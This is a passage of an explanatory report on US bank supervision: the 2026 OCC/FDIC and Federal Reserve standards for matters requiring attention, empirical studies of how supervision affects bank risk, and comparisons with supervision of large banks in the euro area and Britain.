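The OCC and the FDIC adopted a joint rule on August 27, 2026, and it took effect in early November. Under the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bank engages in an unsafe or unsound practice when something it does or neglects to do, by itself or combined with other conduct, meets two conditions:

1. It is "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation".
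2. It either has already "materially harmed the financial condition of the institution" or, if continued, is likely to do so or to "present a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund".

Financial harm means losses or other damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Reputational harm counts only if it affects the bank's finances. The agencies declined to give "likely" a percentage or a time limit, but the harm must be more than possible. This standard is stricter than a definition some courts had used since the 1960s, which covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss.

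An MRA also requires imprudent conduct, but examiners need less certainty about future harm. Imprudent conduct qualifies if continuing it "could reasonably be expected to" cause the same kinds of harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, or if it has already caused material harm. Examiners can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law, without showing imprudence. The agencies intend to do this only for substantive violations, such as those that are widespread, involve misconduct by insiders or have more than a minimal effect on customers.

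Both tests vary with the bank, so a smaller harm can count as material at a larger or riskier one. Managers need not show a supervisory observation to the board. Examiners can turn an observation into a matter requiring attention (MRA) only if the bank or its circumstances have changed, even if the bank has ignored it for years.

The Federal Reserve did not join the rule. Its staff follow *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams 2026), a memo by two senior officials dated April 21, 2026. To issue an MRA or MRIA on safety grounds, staff must determine that a deficiency has caused significant financial harm or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank did not fix it in time. An enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice requires either abnormal harm that has already occurred or "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm",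 where abnormal means substantially higher than significant. The vice chair for supervision can grant exceptions. Because this is an internal memo, a future vice chair could replace it far more easily than the other agencies could replace their rule.

Guynn and Williams describe two clear cases of significant harm: a sudden large outflow of cash, and a loss that leaves the bank less than well capitalised. Staff may calculate the loss using the market value of the bank's assets, which partly corrects the blind spot in prompt corrective action.

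The memo also makes findings easier to close. Once a bank has fixed a problem, examiners should close the finding without waiting to see whether the fix lasts. If the fix fails, they can issue a new finding. If a bank discovers a problem itself and promptly starts a reasonable fix, examiners will normally record only an observation. This gives managers a reason to be candid, but it also means the bank's first promise to fix a serious problem may not be binding.

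In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began applying its new standards to old findings. It had about 1,600 MRAs and MRIAs outstanding at the end of 2025, excluding those at smaller foreign banks, and more than 1,000 of them were at community banks. By the end of March it had closed some because the banks had fixed the problems. It had closed others or turned them into observations because they did not meet the new standards. It planned to finish reviewing the rest with banks and other regulators by the middle of the year.

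### Do minor findings hide the serious ones?

Bowman and the heads of the other agencies believe that examiners had issued so many findings about procedures and paperwork that banks and supervisors lost sight of the dangerous problems. Their best example is Silicon Valley Bank, where findings on technology far outnumbered the one on interest-rate risk. Findings are also expensive for banks. The OCC estimates that issuing fewer under the new rule will save them more than $100 million a year, partly on consultants.

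Michael Barr and other critics of the changes reply that by the time examiners can prove that financial harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent it. Some commenters on the rule feared that it would stop agencies from addressing unlikely but disastrous risks. A strategy with a 5 percent chance of ruining a bank in any year has about a 40 percent chance of ruining it over ten years. Because the rule sets no time limit, an examiner could argue that ruin is likely enough, but the bank would presumably argue for a shorter period.

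The critics also see poor procedures as an early warning of losses. The agencies rejected this view, citing their supervisory experience but no data. The OCC conceded that the narrower MRA standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, but considered this unlikely.

Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank put off a review of interest-rate risk to work on governance and internal audit, and the new standards should discourage that choice. But officials postponed a rating and left an agreement in draft because they wanted more evidence, not because of the number of findings. The new standards require them to gather still more evidence before they issue an order, and Guynn and Williams set no deadline for completing one.

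### The new MRA test applied to two problems

Suppose a bank has $15 billion in capital and $100 billion in long-term bonds, which lose about 6 percent of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. Its model wrongly indicates that higher rates would hardly affect the bank. Under the OCC and FDIC's test, an examiner must first show that the bank is departing from prudent practice. This is straightforward, since a prudent bank would measure such a large risk reliably.

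The examiner then has to connect the faulty model to financial harm. At a bank with few long-term bonds, the same fault might deserve only an observation. At this bank, a rise in interest rates of two percentage points would cost about $12 billion and leave only $3 billion of capital. If the examiner can show that such a rise is reasonably foreseeable, the problem qualifies for an MRA. An examiner who has done this calculation is also more likely to write a finding about the bonds, whereas the examiners at Silicon Valley Bank only asked for a better model.

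Examiners would have struggled to meet this test early enough to help Silicon Valley Bank. The agencies say that examiners could have considered a large rise in rates reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. But the bank could have protected itself most cheaply in late 2021. That September, every Federal Reserve policymaker projected that the central bank's main interest rate would still be below 1 percent at the end of 2022; it was above 4 percent by then. The agencies accept that a foreseeable outcome need not be the most likely one, so an examiner could still have made the case, but the bank could have cited the Federal Reserve's own projections in response.

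Suppose a bank with $1 trillion in assets sets sales targets so high that hundreds of employees report colleagues for opening accounts without customers' consent. Ignoring those reports is plainly imprudent, but the financial harm is hard to show because empty accounts cost the bank little. Wells Fargo's first penalties, in 2016, came to less than 1 percent of its profit that year. The scandal eventually cost the bank far more, but few examiners in 2010 could have shown that such a loss was reasonably foreseeable. At a large bank, examiners may assess the harm to a single business line, but not to a product too small to matter to the bank as a whole.

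The examiner could instead try to show a violation of law. Opening accounts without consent can violate federal consumer financial law, but the OCC and the FDIC will not issue MRAs for such violations at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has that responsibility. The examiner would need to find another banking law that applied, perhaps the ban on false entries in a bank's records, and evidence that employees had broken it. Complaints alone would not prove this, so the examiner would have to test a sample of accounts. Without that evidence, the examiner could make only an observation.

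The agencies recognised part of this difficulty. They had planned to apply the new definition of an unsafe or unsound practice to individuals as well as banks, but limited it to banks because one person's misconduct would rarely do material harm to a large bank. As a result, the OCC might be able to penalise a manager for an unsafe or unsound sales practice but not the manager's bank.

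## Does closer supervision make banks safer?

Most studies that credibly measure the effect find that closer supervision makes small and mid-sized banks take less risk. None of them tests resident teams at the largest banks. Cases such as Silicon Valley Bank can't settle the question, because outsiders rarely hear about the banks that examiners kept out of trouble.

### Why a plain comparison misleads

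Supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them, so simply comparing hours with outcomes would make closer supervision appear to endanger banks. Hirtle and colleagues found that, among bank holding companies of similar size and type, those rated 3 or worse received two to three times as many supervisory hours as the best rated. Supervisory hours at Silicon Valley Bank more than tripled between 2019 and 2022, before the bank failed.

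Following the same bank over time doesn't isolate the effect of supervision. A weak economy can make banks riskier and stretch supervisors at the same time, as Manela (2018) noted in a discussion of *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*. *Bank Supervision*, a literature review by Hirtle and Kovner (2021), reports that banks generally take less risk after a public enforcement action. But agencies take these actions when a bank is doing badly, and some of the banks would have recovered anyway.

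Economists therefore look for banks whose supervision differed for reasons unrelated to their risk, such as a district boundary, an office move or a calendar date. How credible each study is depends on how likely it is that the reason was unrelated to risk.

### Big banks in small districts

The boundaries of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts date from the 1913 Federal Reserve Act, and the geography of banking has changed a good deal since then. At the end of 2014, the largest holding company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A $20 billion bank would therefore have been prominent in St. Louis but not in New York. Hirtle and colleagues guessed that each Reserve Bank gives extra attention to the largest banks in its district, whatever their size nationally.

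The Federal Reserve's time records for 2006 to 2014 supported the guess. The study defined "top" banks as the five largest in each district, plus any others close in size to the fifth. Supervisors spent more than twice as many hours on these banks as their size, complexity, performance and confidential ratings would predict. The study then matched each top bank with two similar banks in other districts, where they ranked lower, and compared the banks' results from 1991 to 2014.

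Non-performing loans, on which borrowers have fallen seriously behind, were roughly 15 to 25 percent lower at the top banks, and profits were steadier. By one estimate, 20 percent more supervisory hours is associated with 9 to 10 percent lower volatility of earnings, which protects a bank from failure about as well as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. That estimate is scaled down from a comparison between banks whose hours differed by a factor of about two, so it assumes that a small increase works like a large one.

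The top banks' greater safety did not come with lower profits or slower growth. Their capital ratios were no higher than those of their matches, so the difference in safety came from better loans and steadier earnings. They also set aside about as much money for loan losses as their matches did, although they had fewer bad loans, which is a sign of caution.

The two groups differed little in ordinary years and much more when the industry was in trouble, in the early 1990s and around 2001 and 2008. According to Liberty Street Economics' *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* (2020), consumer loans were an exception, perhaps because lenders make them by credit score and examiners have less to add. Cautious lending brings few visible benefits until borrowers start to default, so a study of only good years could easily make supervision look useless.

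These results depend on the assumption that a bank's rank in its district affects its risk only through supervision, which may not be quite true. The leading bank in a region may have loyal customers and a valuable name, and therefore more to lose from a reckless bet. Hirtle and colleagues matched banks on their share of local deposits, and in further tests accounted for the banks' stock market value and conditions in each district. The results held, but the researchers accept that they cannot rule out such explanations. The evidence from share prices was also weaker than that from accounts. Overall, the study provides more convincing evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

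The study also can't show which part of the supervisors' work helped. The hours include meetings, reading and examinations, and the data don't separate time at the bank from time at the Reserve Bank.

### The office that moved to Dallas

An administrative accident in 1983 nearly stopped supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) used it in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* to study savings institutions, which mainly made home loans. These institutions had their own system of 12 regional Federal Home Loan Banks, under the board in Washington that later took over the Lincoln Savings case. Examiners from Washington checked the books, while the regional banks' supervisors visited the institutions, judged their loans and managers, and asked for corrections.

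The board moved the ninth district's headquarters from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, and Arkansas's delegation in Congress no longer had the influence to keep it. The move happened within months and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Nearly all who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Two field agents, Bill Churchill and Charles Brooks, split almost 500 institutions and 550,000 square miles between them.

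Examinations per institution fell by 28 percent, and many of the remaining ones lasted only part of a day. Supervision took about two years to return to normal. At the start of 1986, the board's chairman borrowed 250 staff from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations.

Kandrac and Schlusche's 2018 draft gives detailed estimates, and the published article reports the same pattern. The draft compares federally chartered institutions in the ninth district with those elsewhere, which followed the same rules. Risky property investments, such as construction loans, rose by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets more in the ninth district than elsewhere, and the gap had passed 7 points by the end of 1985. Institutions in the district also grew 15 to 21 percent more. They used accounting devices to report slightly higher capital ratios. Without those devices, their capital fell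 by about 1 percent of assets relative to institutions elsewhere.

The draft estimates that the lapse caused about 24 additional failures, at a cost to the insurance fund of $5.4 billion. Nobody could observe which institutions would otherwise have survived, so the estimate takes how strongly risky assets predicted failure in other districts and applies that relationship to the extra risk in the ninth. The failures there were also unusually expensive. Institutions that failed in the ninth district were about three times as likely as those that failed elsewhere to have been short of required capital a year earlier, which suggests that supervisors were slow to close them.

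The Texas property boom and the fall in oil prices do not seem to explain the increase in risky lending. Commercial banks in the same places, with similar size, capital and mortgage lending, could make the same risky loans but had different supervisors, and their risky lending did not increase. The result also held when the authors excluded Texas, and when they compared only Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil.

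The extra risk-taking stopped when the borrowed staff arrived, although they knew nothing about the institutions beforehand. They sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. Supervisors evidently do not need to be familiar with a bank when the abuses are crude and they have the authority and time to pursue them.

This is the best evidence that supervision restrains risk, but the conditions were extreme. Savings institutions had little capital left to lose, and Congress had just given them new ways to take risks. The loss of staff was also far larger than the cut of about 30 percent now planned for the Federal Reserve's supervision division in Washington. The episode is better evidence for having supervisors at all than for adding another examiner to a team of 20.

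### More frequent visits and nearer offices

US law lets small, healthy banks go longer between examinations than larger ones, and the size limit has changed over time. Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu (2014) compared banks just above and just below the limit, which are much alike except that examiners must visit the larger ones more often. Hirtle and Kovner report that the banks examined more often had higher profits and lower loan losses. The design is strong, but it applies only to banks near the limit, which are small.

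Yadav Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela (2021) studied what happened when a supervisory agency closed field offices and staff farther away took over supervision of the banks. Hirtle and Kovner report that the banks became riskier, as does an earlier draft by Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), which describes higher borrowing and a higher probability of failure. An agency might close an office because local banking is in decline, so the result depends on a good comparison with banks that kept their office.

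On average, banks became riskier when their examiners moved away. This suggests that cultural capture, in which examiners grow too fond of a bank, was not the main effect of having them nearby. For these banks, the loss of knowledge or attention apparently mattered more than any gain in independence. But the same may not be true of embedded examiners, who see a bank's managers much more than examiners who only live in the same county.

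In *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (2026), Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues studied what examiners learn from being close to banks. They collected the Federal Reserve's confidential ratings from 25,245 examinations of 2,593 holding companies between 2005 and 2023. A statistical model using earlier ratings, financial reports and market data explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in these ratings. The researchers treated the rest as a measure of what examiners add through private information and judgement.

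Ratings from on-site examinations were 0.027 of a grade further from the model's predictions than ratings from off-site ones, an increase of about 12 percent in the average gap. Ratings from examiners based more than 50 miles from a bank were 0.033 of a grade closer to the predictions. Both differences are small on a five-grade scale. The effect of on-site work was concentrated in privately held companies, with almost no effect at publicly traded ones, about which investors and analysts already publish a great deal.

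A larger gap between an examiner's rating and the model's prediction does not necessarily mean the rating is better, since an examiner's mistakes would also create gaps. The paper answers that the gaps predict what banks do next. After a rating one grade tougher than predicted, a bank's assets fell by 5.9 percent and its capital ratio rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. But ratings themselves affect banks, and a bank might also shrink after a bad rating it did not deserve. The lenient ratings are more informative. If examiners had been lenient because they knew something good about a bank, its loans should have performed well. Instead, non-performing loans later rose by 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.3 percent. Either the leniency was misplaced or it encouraged the bank to take more risk.

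### What happened when examiners worked from home

The pandemic forced examiners out of banks in March 2020, but this was not a clean test of whether they need to be there, because several other things changed at once. According to the Boston Fed's *Ensuring ‘safety and soundness’ amid COVID-19* (2022), examiners first cut back on examinations so that banks could concentrate on their customers, then resumed them entirely remotely a few months later. Supervision was therefore lighter for a while as well as remote. Banks also faced a sudden recession, and the government spent heavily to keep their borrowers solvent.

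In the dissertation *The Effect of Off-Site Examination*, Whan Kyu Shin tries to separate these influences by comparing banks near a supervisor's field office with banks farther away. Examiners should already have known more about the nearby banks, so losing on-site visits should have mattered more at the distant ones. Shin found that the distant banks shifted toward riskier assets and prepared less cautiously for loan losses. Those that took more risk were also less profitable, particularly if they had little capital. This supports on-site examination, but the distant banks may serve different local economies, and the pandemic did not affect all places equally.

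Beyhaghi and colleagues found that the effect of distance hardly changed during the pandemic, but the gap between on-site and off-site ratings grew, with off-site ratings even closer to the model. Examiners may have learned less remotely, or they may have been reluctant to depart from the figures in such unusual conditions.

The supervisors themselves were more positive. In *Bank examinations during COVID-19*, the Minneapolis Fed judged that virtual examinations had worked well despite some challenges. But it was assessing its own work soon afterwards, before any weaknesses it had missed were likely to cause losses.

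The lesson for large banks is uncertain. The biggest American banks are publicly traded, and on-site examination barely affected the ratings of such companies. Before the pandemic, the dedicated teams that supervise these banks also already had remote access and had known the managers for years. But ratings are a coarse measure, and an examiner might learn something in a corridor that leads to an important finding without changing the rating.

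### What stricter examiners do

Supervisors can differ both in how much attention they pay and in how severely they judge the same facts. For many state-chartered banks, a state agency and a federal one take turns leading examinations on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used this rotation to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Some banks responded to a lenient supervisor by putting off corrections until the stricter one arrived.

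*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses the same rotation to study the 2008 crisis. Some banks happened to be due for a federal examination as the crisis began. At the end of 2007 they had looked almost identical to the other banks in size, capital and ratings, but they were more likely to receive a poor rating early. Supervisors were short of staff, so they kept concentrating on the banks they had already identified as troubled. The table gives the estimates that Correia and colleagues presented in February 2026.

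| Outcome | Average | Effect of stricter supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing in the crisis | 3.4% | 3.2 percentage points higher |
| Time to closure, among failed banks | 962 days | 432 days shorter |
| Cost to the insurance fund, as a share of the failed bank's assets | 22% | 9 percentage points lower |
| Growth in loans, 2008 to 2013 | 14% | 6 percentage points lower |
| Growth in branches, 2008 to 2013 | 6% | 3 percentage points lower |

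Stricter supervision made banks more likely to fail, which seems to contradict the evidence from Dallas, but the timing was different. Dallas lost its supervisors while savings institutions were still deciding what to buy, when supervision can still prevent losses. By 2008 many banks had already made their bad loans, so a strict examiner could only make them admit their losses, stop them from paying their remaining capital to shareholders, and close those that were beyond rescue. The cost of bank failures is therefore a better measure of a supervisor's performance during a crisis than the number of failures.

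The time and cost estimates come from only 116 failed banks, and the cost estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Stricter supervisors may also have closed banks in better shape, which would lower the average cost even if earlier closure saved nothing on any particular bank.

Correia and colleagues also measured how well ratings predict failure. Given one bank that will fail within a year and one that will not, the ratings correctly identify the failing bank about 96 percent of the time. Part of this accuracy is circular, because supervisors decide when to close a bank. For failures four to five years away, the ratings are right only 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 78 percent for a model that uses public figures on earnings, capital, funding and loan growth. Examiners are very good at recognising a bank that is close to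 failure, but they give too little weight to the rapid growth that often comes before it, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.

Examiners also act as auditors. Banks, especially those in difficulty, often correct their published accounts just after an examination. These corrections explain up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital in the five years before they failed. Without examiners, some of those banks would have looked healthy for longer.

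### The cost to borrowers

Stricter supervision may make banks safer simply by making them lend less. In the 2008 crisis, lending fell even in categories with relatively few defaults, so some sound businesses probably lost access to credit. Hirtle and Kovner report that studies of the euro area, where the European Central Bank took over supervision of large banks in 2014, also found lower risk and less lending, at least at first.

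Other studies suggest that banks mainly stop lending to the wrong borrowers. Andrea Passalacqua and colleagues (2021) studied surprise inspections of small banks in Italy. Inspected banks reclassified more loans as non-performing and cut their lending, but only to troubled firms. Lending recovered over the following quarters as the banks moved credit to healthy firms. In Portugal, Diana Bonfim and colleagues (2023) found that on-site inspections made banks less willing to refinance "zombie" firms, which survive only because their lenders keep extending credit. Refinancing these firms can let a bank avoid admitting a loss, which an inspector can detect by reading the loan files. The inspectors in these studies were visiting outsiders, so the results support on-site inspections but don't show that supervisors should be based at the bank.

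In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2019) even found that stricter supervision increased lending. They studied the abolition of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had let IndyMac backdate its capital. After the agency's savings banks moved to stricter supervisors, their lending to small businesses rose by roughly 10 percent. Granja and Leuz think the new supervisors made the banks correct weaknesses in management and lending practices. The increase came mainly from banks with plenty of capital, which can admit losses and keep lending, whereas banks near the minimum have to shrink. This difference helps to reconcile the result with the 2008 evidence.

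The direct cost of supervision is modest compared with the losses at stake. Beyhaghi and colleagues cite annual figures from 2019 and 2020 totaling about $3.9 billion for the three federal agencies. The extra failures around Dallas, in one district of a smaller industry, are estimated to have cost more than $10 billion in 2018 prices. Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend (2021) modeled how the Federal Reserve divides its supervisory hours. By their rough calculation, the benefits of more supervision would exceed its cost, and the Federal Reserve could also gain by moving hours between districts and toward riskier banks. Neither comparison includes banks' compliance spending or the value of loans they do not make.

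### The largest banks and the rarest losses

No published study appears to have compared a resident team with an otherwise similar team that worked elsewhere. The New York Fed's withdrawal of its resident teams from the banks it supervised offered a chance to make this comparison, but it involved only about a dozen firms, and their capital rules and stress tests were changing in the same years.

The best studies leave out the largest banks. Hirtle and colleagues could not find a match for any top bank with more than about $100 billion in assets, so their method excludes JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and, by its final years, Silicon Valley Bank. The state and federal rotation does not cover nationally chartered banks. Applying the results to the largest banks therefore requires a guess. Each additional examiner might add little at a bank that already has a large team. But *The Economics of Bank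 Supervision*, by Eisenbach and his co-authors, reports that supervisory hours rise more slowly than a bank's size. The largest banks may therefore get too little attention for their importance, although the paper suggests that supervision has economies of scale, in which case the slower rise would be harmless.

The usual measures also detect some dangers better than others. Bad loans build up over years and show up in the accounts. Silicon Valley Bank's bonds were never going to default, and its profits looked healthy until interest rates rose. The fake accounts at Wells Fargo would hardly have affected its loan losses. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a discussion of the papers by Beyhaghi and Correia and their colleagues, cautions that those papers mostly reflect slowly building stress and that the next episode may be different.

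Judging supervision by counting catastrophes would take far too long. Suppose that each of the eight largest American banks had a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss in any year, independently of the others, and that better supervision cut this to 0.5 percent. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe at any of them would rise from about 20 percent to about 45 percent. Such a period would therefore be unsurprising under either system, and a single catastrophe would not prove that supervision had failed.

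## How do other countries supervise their largest banks?

Supervisors in the euro area, Britain, Switzerland, Canada and Australia follow their largest banks all year from their own offices and go to the banks for meetings and inspections. When foreign supervisors advised the OCC in 2013 to move its examiners out of the banks, they were recommending the normal practice abroad. Laws and banking systems differ too much between countries for a comparison to show which arrangement works better. But when a large bank fails abroad, its supervisor's records can show whether working outside the bank kept officials from seeing or stopping the trouble.

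### Joint supervisory teams in the euro area

The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks in November 2014, partly because many officials thought national supervisors had been too protective of their own countries' banks. At the start of 2023 it directly supervised 111 banks. National authorities still supervise more than 2,000 smaller ones.

Each large bank that the ECB supervises has a joint supervisory team. According to the ECB's *Joint Supervisory Teams*, a coordinator at the ECB leads the team, and sub-coordinators from the national supervisors each take charge of a subject or a region. A bank with subsidiaries in several countries therefore has supervisors from those countries on its team. In 2023, national authorities contributed about 850 full-time staff to the teams, or seven to eight per bank, in addition to the ECB's staff.

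The coordinator of a Joint Supervisory Team generally comes from a different country than the bank. Danièle Nouy, who then chaired the ECB's supervisory board, told a member of the European Parliament that this was meant to foster neutrality (Nouy (2017), in *State of play regarding the nationality of Joint Supervisory Team coordinators*). An Italian official supervising an Italian bank might hesitate to recommend a measure that would embarrass the Italian government or a former colleague in Rome. Coordinators serve for three to five years, and other team members also rotate.

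A foreign coordinator has to learn the bank's national law and may sometimes face a language barrier, because banks have the right to deal with the ECB in their own language. The coordinator will then depend more on the national sub-coordinators, who may have the loyalties the rule is meant to avoid.

### Inspectors from outside the team

The ECB separates monitoring from inspection. The joint team monitors the bank from outside, and a different group of inspectors, who must act independently of the team, examines it on site. In 2022 the ECB carried out more than 200 of these investigations, about two per bank. Inspectors typically spend 4 to 16 weeks on site. *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026) reports that the whole process, from the start to the final report, took 29 weeks on average in 2026, down from 33 the year before.

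National authorities supply about 85 percent of the inspectors, according to the ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025), so inspections could be less neutral than the choice of coordinator suggests. To counter this, the ECB puts some teams under a leader from another country or from its own staff, and adds outsiders to other teams.

Inspectors who have never worked with a bank's managers have less reason to be lenient with them. But separating them from the joint team caused a practical problem, according to a review the ECB commissioned from four senior European and non-European supervisors (Dahlgren, Himino and colleagues, 2023, *Assessment of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process*). The inspectors gave their findings directly to the bank, and the joint team decided afterwards which ones required formal measures. Because the bank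 had already seen every finding, the team tended to issue a measure for each, however minor. The reviewers suggested that inspectors give their reports to the team first, so that both groups could choose the important findings together.

By August 2026, members of the joint teams were taking part in inspections. This should help inspectors ask better questions and speed up the follow-up. It also makes inspections a less independent check on the team, because a member who has supervised the bank for years may explain away something an outsider would find odd.

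Inspections seem to have lasting effects. Palligkinis, Jo and Demartis (2026), in *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks’ commercial real estate risk*, found that after on-site inspections banks raised their coverage ratios (the share of bad loans for which they have set money aside) and kept them higher. After more limited targeted reviews, the ratios rose at once but soon fell back. The ECB chooses which banks to inspect, so some of this difference may be due to differences between the banks. The inspectors visited the banks rather than being based there, as in the Italian and Portuguese studies.

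Banks also have considerable influence over what the ECB's specialists examine. Large banks may calculate some of their capital requirements with their own models, but they need permission to change those models. *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (Donnery and Amis, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent of on-site model investigations begin mainly because a bank has asked for such permission. Since October 1, 2026, banks have been able to introduce important model changes sooner, subject to safeguards. The ECB hopes that this and other reforms will free its specialists to investigate the models that worry them most.

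### A yearly demand for capital

Once a year the joint team assesses the bank's business model, its governance and risk management, and the risks to its capital and liquidity. It starts with scores that a computer calculates from set indicators, then adjusts them using its knowledge of the bank. Other ECB staff compare the results across banks, and the bank comments on a draft. The supervisory board, which has a representative from every participating country, then decides.

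The decision sets a "Pillar 2 requirement", which is capital the bank must hold on top of the minimum for all banks. If a bank has €200 billion in risk-weighted assets and the ECB sets the requirement at 2.5 percent, the bank needs another €5 billion of capital. The ECB also gives "Pillar 2 guidance", a further amount to cover losses in a severe recession. The guidance is not legally binding, but banks treat it much as if it were.

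Since 2020 the ECB has published each bank's Pillar 2 requirement, but not its Pillar 2 guidance or supervisory scores. Investors can therefore see roughly how risky the ECB considers a bank. In the United States, the Federal Reserve publishes capital requirements based on stress tests, but these do not reflect examiners' judgement of a bank's managers. The European practice suggests that supervisors can reveal part of their opinion of a bank without frightening its depositors, though this is limited evidence because a single percentage does not show depositors what is wrong.

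### The 2023 review and the reforms that followed

Dahlgren and her colleagues praised the ECB for strengthening banks' capital but found its approach "too capital centric". More capital helps a bank survive the losses that poor governance causes, but does not improve the governance. They also found that the yearly review could take up to 14 months and that banks' scores rarely changed.

The ECB had about 12,000 measures open at the end of 2022, more than 100 per bank, and half of them came from findings of medium or high severity. The eight largest US groups had about 15 open findings each from the Federal Reserve at the end of 2025, though the ECB counts many minor points that an American examiner might leave out. Missing an ECB deadline had no automatic consequence. The ECB could penalise banks, but BusinessLIVE's *ECB streamlines to focus on lapses of eurozone banks* (2024) reports that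 long exchanges with wayward banks had weakened this power.

The ECB began to change the process in 2024. Teams now examine a core set of risks every year and others over several years, and banks receive the final decision by the end of October, six weeks earlier than before. In 2026, the ECB also introduced a new method for setting capital requirements. Previously, teams chose a total from a range that depended on the bank's average score, then divided it among risks using the bank's own estimates. They now set an amount for each risk and add up the amounts, so a bank can see which weakness is raising its requirement.

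Since July 2025, banks have certified their own fixes for minor problems. They must keep the evidence for five years, and supervisors check a sample. For serious problems, the ECB has set out steps that escalate from recommendations to binding requirements, periodic penalty payments and sanctions. In November 2025 it charged the Spanish bank Abanca less than €200,000 for completing an assessment of its climate risks late. The sum was trivial for a bank of that size, but it was an automatic penalty for delay, which the OCC's 2010 finding on complaints at Wells Fargo did not carry.

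In 2025 banks closed 1,200 more measures than the ECB issued, and the number outstanding fell by another 600 in 2026, according to Starling Insights (2026), a publication of the firm that Bowman hired to review the Federal Reserve. In October the ECB was due to start reviewing old measures and dropping those that no longer matter. The decline may not mean that banks are fixing problems faster, since the ECB now also asks for less proof. The American agencies have been reducing their findings too, but the ECB has not required its supervisors to show that a weakness is likely to cause financial harm.

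### Britain after Royal Bank of Scotland

Before the 2008 crisis, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised Britain's largest banks using an approach it called "close and continuous". A small team regularly met the bank's senior managers and heads of risk and audit, read their reports, and periodically made a formal assessment of the bank's risks. The team concentrated on whether the bank had competent managers and sound systems, and rarely tested the loans and trading positions itself.

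In October 2007, as credit markets were seizing up, Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) led the purchase of much of ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank, for about €71 billion. RBS had based its review of ABN AMRO largely on two folders of paper and a CD. The British government had to rescue RBS a year later and eventually put in £45.5 billion.

In *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the FSA blamed the bank's managers and board first, but conceded that flaws in its own approach had provided "insufficient challenge" (Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS*). The FSA had been "too focused on conduct regulation", meaning how firms treat customers, and had supervised major banks' soundness inadequately (MoneyWeek's *FSA sees mix of factors behind the failure of RBS*). Only about half a dozen people had worked on RBS, one of the largest banks in the world.

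The FSA team supervising RBS had mostly done what the FSA expected, at a time when ministers wanted regulators to burden business less. This suggests that the team was lenient more because of official policy than because its members had grown sympathetic to the bank. The case also shows that continuity achieves little by itself, since the team was in regular contact with RBS for years but had neither the staff nor the instructions to question its strategy. Working inside the bank would only have given the team more contact.

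Mark Hoban, a Treasury minister, told Parliament in December 2011 that Britain needed "much more engagement by better qualified banking supervisors" (Parallel Parliament's *Royal Bank of Scotland (FSA Report) Debate* (2011)). In 2013 the government split the FSA in two. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, now supervises the soundness of banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises how firms treat customers. The PRA's supervisors no longer have to choose between the two tasks, but each agency could leave a scandal like the one at Wells Fargo to the other.

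The PRA tells its supervisors to judge whether a bank's plans are sensible, even if the bank is obeying every rule. It places each bank in one of five stages according to how close it is to failing, and supervisors expect to take stronger steps at each later stage. The PRA uses judgement to assign the stages, so it can respond to dangers that capital ratios don't reflect, but its officials can also put off moving a bank to the next stage. Its teams still work from the PRA's offices rather than at the banks.

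Since 2016, British banks have also had to record which senior manager is responsible for each important part of the business. If something goes wrong in that part, the regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 the two agencies fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The fine came less than two years after the offence, whereas some of the OCC's cases against Wells Fargo executives lasted more than five years after the agency brought charges.

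### Outside experts at the bank's expense

British regulators can also send in outside experts at the bank's expense. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can require a report from a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator sets the questions, and the bank usually proposes a firm for the regulator's approval and signs the contract. Since 2013, the regulator has also been able to appoint the expert itself and charge the bank for the work.

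These reviews let a small agency use specialists it could not afford to employ. But an expert who hopes for more work from banks has a reason to be lenient, and the agency's own staff learn less than they would by doing the work themselves. Appointing the expert directly reduces the first problem, though the expert may still want other banks as clients.

The reports are normally confidential. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority commissioned one from the consulting firm Promontory on how RBS had treated struggling small businesses. It received the report in 2016 and published only a summary. A parliamentary committee published the full text in 2018, so the businesses had to wait more than a year to read it.

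### Credit Suisse and the limits of finding fault

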